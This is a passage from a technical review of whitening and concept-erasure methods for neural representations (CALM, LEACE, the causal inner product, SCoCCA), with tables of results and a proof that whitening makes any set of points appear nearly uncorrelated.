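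Belo and colleagues expect this to reduce the model's capacity to process harmful behaviour. But the change comes after the last layer, so it can't affect the computation that produced the vector. It can only change which token comes next, and therefore the text that later steps depend on.

A person then names each axis after looking at the ten answers most aligned with it. In Gemma 2 9B, one harmful axis had identity theft at its positive end and bomb making at its negative end. A singular vector and its negative fit the data equally well, and nothing in the method gives the two ends related meanings.

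### Results for safety and ordinary ability

The main test used perplexity, which measures how unlikely a text is under a model. A perplexity of 4 means the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens. CALM should raise the perplexity of harmful answers and leave that of harmless ones unchanged. The last column of the table gives the share of requests for which the harmful answer had the lower perplexity. ProFS is an earlier method that removes harmful directions without whitening. For each method, the table uses the number of directions that gave the lowest such share while keeping both perplexities below 150.

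| Model | Method (harmful directions removed) | Perplexity, harmless | Perplexity, harmful | Harmful answer likelier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | None | 3.90 | 5.85 | 22.4% |
| | ProFS (5) | 3.92 | 5.86 | 22.3% |
| | CALM (5) | 4.17 | 6.57 | 20.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, pretrained only | None | 5.25 | 3.92 | 77.9% |
| | ProFS (20) | 10.41 | 9.88 | 58.5% |
| | CALM (20) | 10.55 | 12.87 | 44.7% |
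| Phi-3 Mini, instruction-tuned | None | 2.27 | 5.16 | 4.9% |
| | ProFS (5) | 3.47 | 16.34 | 0.8% |
| | CALM (10) | 2.61 | 9.72 | 2.3% |
| Gemma 2, instruction-tuned | None | 3.66 | 6.36 | 12.1% |
| | ProFS (10) | 4.35 | 11.81 | 6.9% |
| | CALM (2) | 7.11 | 79.05 | 5.9% |

CALM helped the pretrained Llama most, but it also doubled the perplexity of harmless answers. It barely helped the instruction-tuned Llama. The Gemma models still worked with one or two directions removed, but with five removed, both perplexities exceeded 150.

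Belo and colleagues credit CALM with 17 of the 24 best values across eight models. This count overstates CALM's advantage because the best values can come from different settings. For the instruction-tuned Llama, removing one direction gave the lowest harmless perplexity, removing five gave the lowest share, and removing twenty gave the highest harmful perplexity, yet all three count towards CALM's total. ProFS was also never run with fewer than five directions removed, the range where harmless answers are damaged least.

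In a second test, the models wrote their own answers and Llama 3.3 70B judged them. CALM produced more harmless answers than the unchanged model in 23 of 32 comparisons, and more than ProFS in 17. The effect varied widely. On one set of 500 harmful requests, CALM raised the number of harmless answers from 26 to 103 for a version of Llama 3 modified not to refuse, but lowered it from 166 to 150 or 139, depending on the setting, for the instruction-tuned Phi-3.

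There is little evidence about the models' ordinary abilities. Mathematics, coding and factual knowledge were not tested. Perplexity was measured on harmless answers, but only on those given in reply to harmful requests. The only other checks were a toxicity classifier and the running time. Llama 3 and Phi-3 took about 3% longer to generate answers.

### LEACE and the least disruptive way to erase a concept

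CALM removes directions that are prominent in harmful answers, but the remaining vector may still contain evidence of harmfulness. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) solved a more precise problem, changing the vectors as little as possible while making a concept undetectable to every linear classifier.

They proved that a concept is undetectable in this sense exactly when all its classes have the same mean vector. Equal means make the concept undetectable because a linear classifier's average output for a class equals its output at the class mean. The average output is then the same for every class, and for any convex loss the classifier does no better than one that always gives that average.

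For a yes-or-no concept, let δ be the difference between the two class means and u the unit vector along Wδ. LEACE computes

r(x) = x − W⁻¹uuᵀW(x − μ).

This is the same sequence as in CALM: whiten, remove, undo the whitening. The difference lies in the choice of direction.

Whitening lets LEACE erase a concept with a smaller change to the activations. In the two-channel layer with covariance matrix [[5, 4], [4, 5]], suppose the activations have zero mean and the two classes differ only in the average of the first channel, x₁. Setting x₁ to zero would erase the concept with a mean squared change of 5. LEACE instead replaces x₁ with 0.8x₂, the best linear prediction of x₁ from the second channel, which erases the concept equally well with a mean squared change of only 1.8.

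In this example, LEACE measures the concept along (1, −0.8), the direction of Σ⁻¹δ, but subtracts it along (1, 0), the direction of δ. A concept whitening layer also uses two directions. It measures the coordinate on an axis q along Wᵀq in the original activations, but changing that coordinate moves the activations along W⁻¹q. The two directions are the same when the activations are already white. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that in this case, the common practice of deleting a concept's direction from a model's activations gives the same result as LEACE.

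Belrose and colleagues used their method to test how much language models rely on parts of speech, such as noun and verb. They erased this information from the input to every layer of LLaMA 7B and measured the prediction error in bits per byte of text. The error rose from 0.69 to 1.73, while erasing a random subspace of the same size left it at 0.69. A similar method that ignores correlations between coordinates raised it to 3.24. That method alone would have led to an overestimate of how much the model needs parts of speech, because much of the increase came from damage to other information.

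Erasure is less complete than the guarantee suggests. After LEACE removed gender from BERT's vectors for short biographies, a classifier's accuracy at naming professions fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The gap between how often it correctly identified men's and women's professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but rose to 0.158 when the researchers refitted the classifier to the erased vectors. LEACE equalizes the average vectors of men and women overall, not within each profession, so a linear classifier can still treat male and female nurses differently. Nonlinear classifiers can also use differences in variance, which can remain when two classes have the same mean. *MANCE* (2026) adds a step that removes the two directions in which the variances differ most.

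### Five ways to find a concept's subspace

Naowarat and colleagues compared LEACE with four other methods. They measured how well a linear classifier could recover the concept from inside and outside each subspace, then repeated this with a second concept. A good subspace for profession, for example, contains all the information about profession and none about gender. They call concept information left outside the subspace "leakage", a term that has a different meaning for concept bottleneck models.

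The table gives accuracies for BERT's profession subspace, with 28 professions. Logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis (LDA) are classifiers whose weights define the subspace. The next two methods use the class means and the covariances between coordinates and labels.

| Method | Profession, inside | Profession, outside | Gender, inside | Gender, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 77.7% | 63.8% | 86.5% | 99.2% |
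| LDA | 76.0% | 63.0% | 73.4% | 99.2% |
| Class means | 72.2% | 29.8% | 99.2% | 85.2% |
| Covariances | 72.0% | 30.0% | 99.2% | 84.8% |
| LEACE | 76.0% | 30.0% | 73.4% | 84.9% |
| Ideal | 74.7% | 30.0% | 53.5% | 99.1% |

As with gender, the classifiers find subspaces that predict the concept well, but most of the information about it remains outside them. Removing the subspace of class means or covariances reduces prediction of the concept to guessing, though these subspaces also contain nearly all the information about gender. LEACE matches LDA inside its subspace and the covariance method outside it. This is expected from the algebra above, because LEACE uses LDA's directions to detect a concept and the covariance method's directions to remove it.

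No method completely separated gender from profession. Even with LEACE, the profession subspace predicts gender far better than chance, and removing that subspace makes gender harder to recover. Some overlap is unavoidable because men and women are not equally common in every profession.

LEACE is guaranteed to remove all linear information about a concept only from the data used to fit it. Naowarat and colleagues tested this on HuBERT, a speech model, by computing the speaker subspace from 40 speakers and removing it from the representations of 40 others. A classifier still identified the new speakers 54.4% of the time, compared with 2.7% for guessing. When they used 1,172 speakers and removed 700 of the 768 dimensions, accuracy fell to 3.7%, but the error rate for recognizing speech sounds rose from 12.2% to 36.6%.

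The same kind of test would suit CALM. If a linear classifier could still tell harmful from harmless answers to a new kind of request after CALM removed the harmful axes, those axes would not contain the concept.

### The causal inner product

Whether two concept directions are perpendicular depends on how one measures angles. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) asked which measure suits a language model. The model turns the preceding text into a context vector λ and has an output vector γ for each token (a word or part of a word). The probability that a token comes next is proportional to exp(λᵀγ).

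For any invertible matrix A, replacing every γ with Aγ and every λ with (A⁻¹)ᵀλ leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Training depends on the vectors only through these probabilities, so it does not determine the angles between output vectors. These transformations include more than the rotations discussed earlier, because A can also stretch the space. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that claims about linear concepts form a family and differ in which representations count as the same.

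Park and colleagues define a concept by pairs of words that differ only in that concept. The pairs king–queen and man–woman should both give the direction from male to female. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary independently of the other. English-to-French and male-to-female are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because a word can't switch to both languages at once. A causal inner product makes the directions of every pair of causally separable concepts perpendicular.

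To find such a product, they assume that separable concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary. If someone draws a word at random from the list, learning that it is French says little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. Let M be the matrix of the inner product, so that concept directions g and h have the product gᵀMh. Park and colleagues prove that Mg is then the direction along which to move the context vector to change the first concept alone. Two such directions are uncorrelated over the vocabulary when

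(Mg)ᵀ Cov(γ) (Mh) = 0.

With M = Cov(γ)⁻¹, this becomes gᵀMh = 0, which is the requirement that separable concepts be perpendicular. Other matrices can satisfy both conditions, but this is the simplest. It also gives the ordinary inner product of the whitened vectors, where the covariance is computed over the vocabulary with every word counted equally.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that in LLaMA-2, directions for gender, translation into French and country-to-capital were perpendicular under this product when the concepts were separable. The definition is limited because truthfulness has no word pairs and one pair can fit several concepts, as *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) notes. The ordinary inner product may also work reasonably well in practice because, as *On the Origins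 of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* argues, training by gradient descent tends to make independent concepts nearly perpendicular.

### Why whitened points look unrelated

Park's group later extended the method to categories such as "animal" in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2025) and found the predicted geometry for over 900 concepts. In 2024, after an early version appeared, critics objected that whitening alone produces much of this geometry. They repeated the analysis with emotions and found joy and sadness nearly perpendicular, although one might expect them to point in opposite directions. Categories made of random words also gave similar results. The most damaging finding was that real categories did too when the output vectors were random and untrained, and so contained no information about the categories.

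The core of the objection is provable. Take n linearly independent points in a space with at least n dimensions, subtract their mean, and put the results in the columns of a matrix X. These columns add up to zero and satisfy no other linear relation, so they span n − 1 dimensions. Their covariance matrix Σ = XXᵀ/n therefore has no inverse. Whitening must use the pseudo-inverse Σ⁺, which inverts the variances in the dimensions that the points span and ignores the rest. The whitened points are the columns of Y = (Σ⁺)^(1/2)X, and their inner products are

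YᵀY = XᵀΣ⁺X = n Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁺X.

The matrix Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁺X projects lists of n numbers onto the row space of X. Because the columns of X satisfy only the one relation, the row space consists of all lists that add up to zero. Projecting onto it means subtracting a list's average from each entry, which is the matrix I − J/n, where J has 1 in every position. Hence

YᵀY = nI − J.

After whitening, each of the n points has squared length n − 1 and each pair has inner product −1, so the cosine between any two points is −1/(n − 1), whatever they mean. This is −0.01 for 101 points but −0.5 for three, so the points look nearly unrelated only when there are many of them.

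Concept directions built from word pairs are even more regular. If two pairs share no word, the J term cancels and their directions are exactly perpendicular. If two pairs start from the same word, as with "king" to "roi" and "king" to its Russian translation, the cosine between their directions is exactly 0.5. Even with meaningless vectors, whitening in this setting would therefore reproduce both predictions of the causal inner product, a cosine of zero for separable concepts and a clear overlap for the two translations.

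Real vocabularies contain many more words than the vectors have dimensions, so the exact result doesn't apply to them. *Linear Algebra and Duality of Neural Networks* (2018) notes that the inner products of whitened samples then form a projection matrix, up to scale, instead of the identity. Whitening n points in d dimensions gives YYᵀ = nI, so the squares of all the inner products add up to n²d. If the whitened points have equal lengths, the average squared cosine over all pairs, counting each point with itself, is exactly 1/d. Individual pairs can still have large cosines, but a typical cosine in 2,048 dimensions is about 0.02.

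A cosine near zero is therefore weak evidence that two concepts are separable, although *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) interprets it as a sign of separability. Larger cosines are more informative if they exceed those from the same analysis of a shuffled or random vocabulary. This objection doesn't refute the theorems of Park and colleagues, which are conditional on the existence of a causal inner product.

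Whether concept whitening preserves real similarities depends on how many vectors determine the whitening matrix. With 256 pictures and maps of 7 × 7 positions, a layer of 512 channels has about 24 vectors per dimension, so real similarities can survive. In ResNet18, pictures of the same concept stayed closer together than pictures of different concepts. But if a layer produced one vector per picture and used batches of 64, full whitening would give every pair in the batch a cosine of −1/63, even if both pictures showed beds. Whitening the seven concept means instead of the pictures would have a similar effect. CALM falls between these cases, with about 10,000 averaged answers for 4,096 dimensions in Llama 3. Belo and colleagues suspect that more examples would make it more stable.

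### Whitening pictures and captions together

*SCoCCA* (Gordon, Levi and Gilboa, 2026) combines whitening with a sparse code for the vision-language model CLIP. CLIP's picture vectors and text vectors occupy different regions of the space even when the picture and text match, which makes it hard to describe a picture using nearby phrases.

Their remedy is canonical correlation analysis (CCA), a classical method for relating two sets of measurements. It whitens the picture vectors and the text vectors separately, then rotates each set so that matching coordinates are as strongly correlated as possible. The rotations come from the singular value decomposition

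Σ_X^(−1/2) Σ_XY Σ_Y^(−1/2) = Q_X S Q_Yᵀ,

where Σ_X and Σ_Y are the covariances within the two sets and Σ_XY those between them. The paired text thus settles the rotation that whitening leaves free. Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, show that CCA is a natural choice for linear models, because matching two models' concepts and translating between their vectors both lead to it.

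The concept directions are the columns of C = Σ_X^(1/2)Q_X, which are directions for changing a vector, like W⁻¹q above. The method then pairs each direction with one class of pictures, such as "beagle", so that the total similarity between directions and class averages is as high as possible. To describe a new picture x, measured from the mean, it finds the coefficients w that minimize

½‖Cw − x‖² + λ Σ |wᵢ|.

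Gordon and colleagues tested this on 500 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They removed a picture's own class from its code and measured how much a classifier's probability for that class fell. They also moved the coefficient to another class and measured how much the new class's probability rose. They compared the results with those from TCAV's concept vectors, SpLiCE (which describes pictures as sparse combinations of words) and Varimax (a classical rotation method).

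| Method | Fall after removal | Rise after the move | Accuracy from the code | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCoCCA | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.04 |
| SpLiCE | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| TCAV | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.28 |
| Varimax | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.15 |

CLIP's own vectors gave an accuracy of 0.75, so the code loses almost no accuracy. The edits are a kind of test that the original concept whitening experiments lacked. TCAV's low score for the second edit shows that a direction that works for removing a concept may not work for adding one.

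The code is less sparse than its name suggests. Accuracy was highest when about half the coefficients were zero, which leaves about 250 active if each class has one direction. The ten largest contributions made up only 30% of the total, measured by squared size, compared with 89% for SpLiCE. A list of the top ten concepts would therefore omit most of what the code uses to reconstruct the image.

The text may also contribute little beyond class labels. The phrases in the concept list have the form "An image of a beagle". If each picture's only text is the phrase for its class, the text embeddings form 500 distinct points in CLIP's 768 dimensions, and the earlier proof applies. If the classes are equally common, whitening would give every pair of class phrases a cosine of −1/499. The phrase for a beagle would then be no closer to the phrase for another hound than to the phrase for a traffic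 light, and any remaining similarity between the two breeds would have to come from the pictures.
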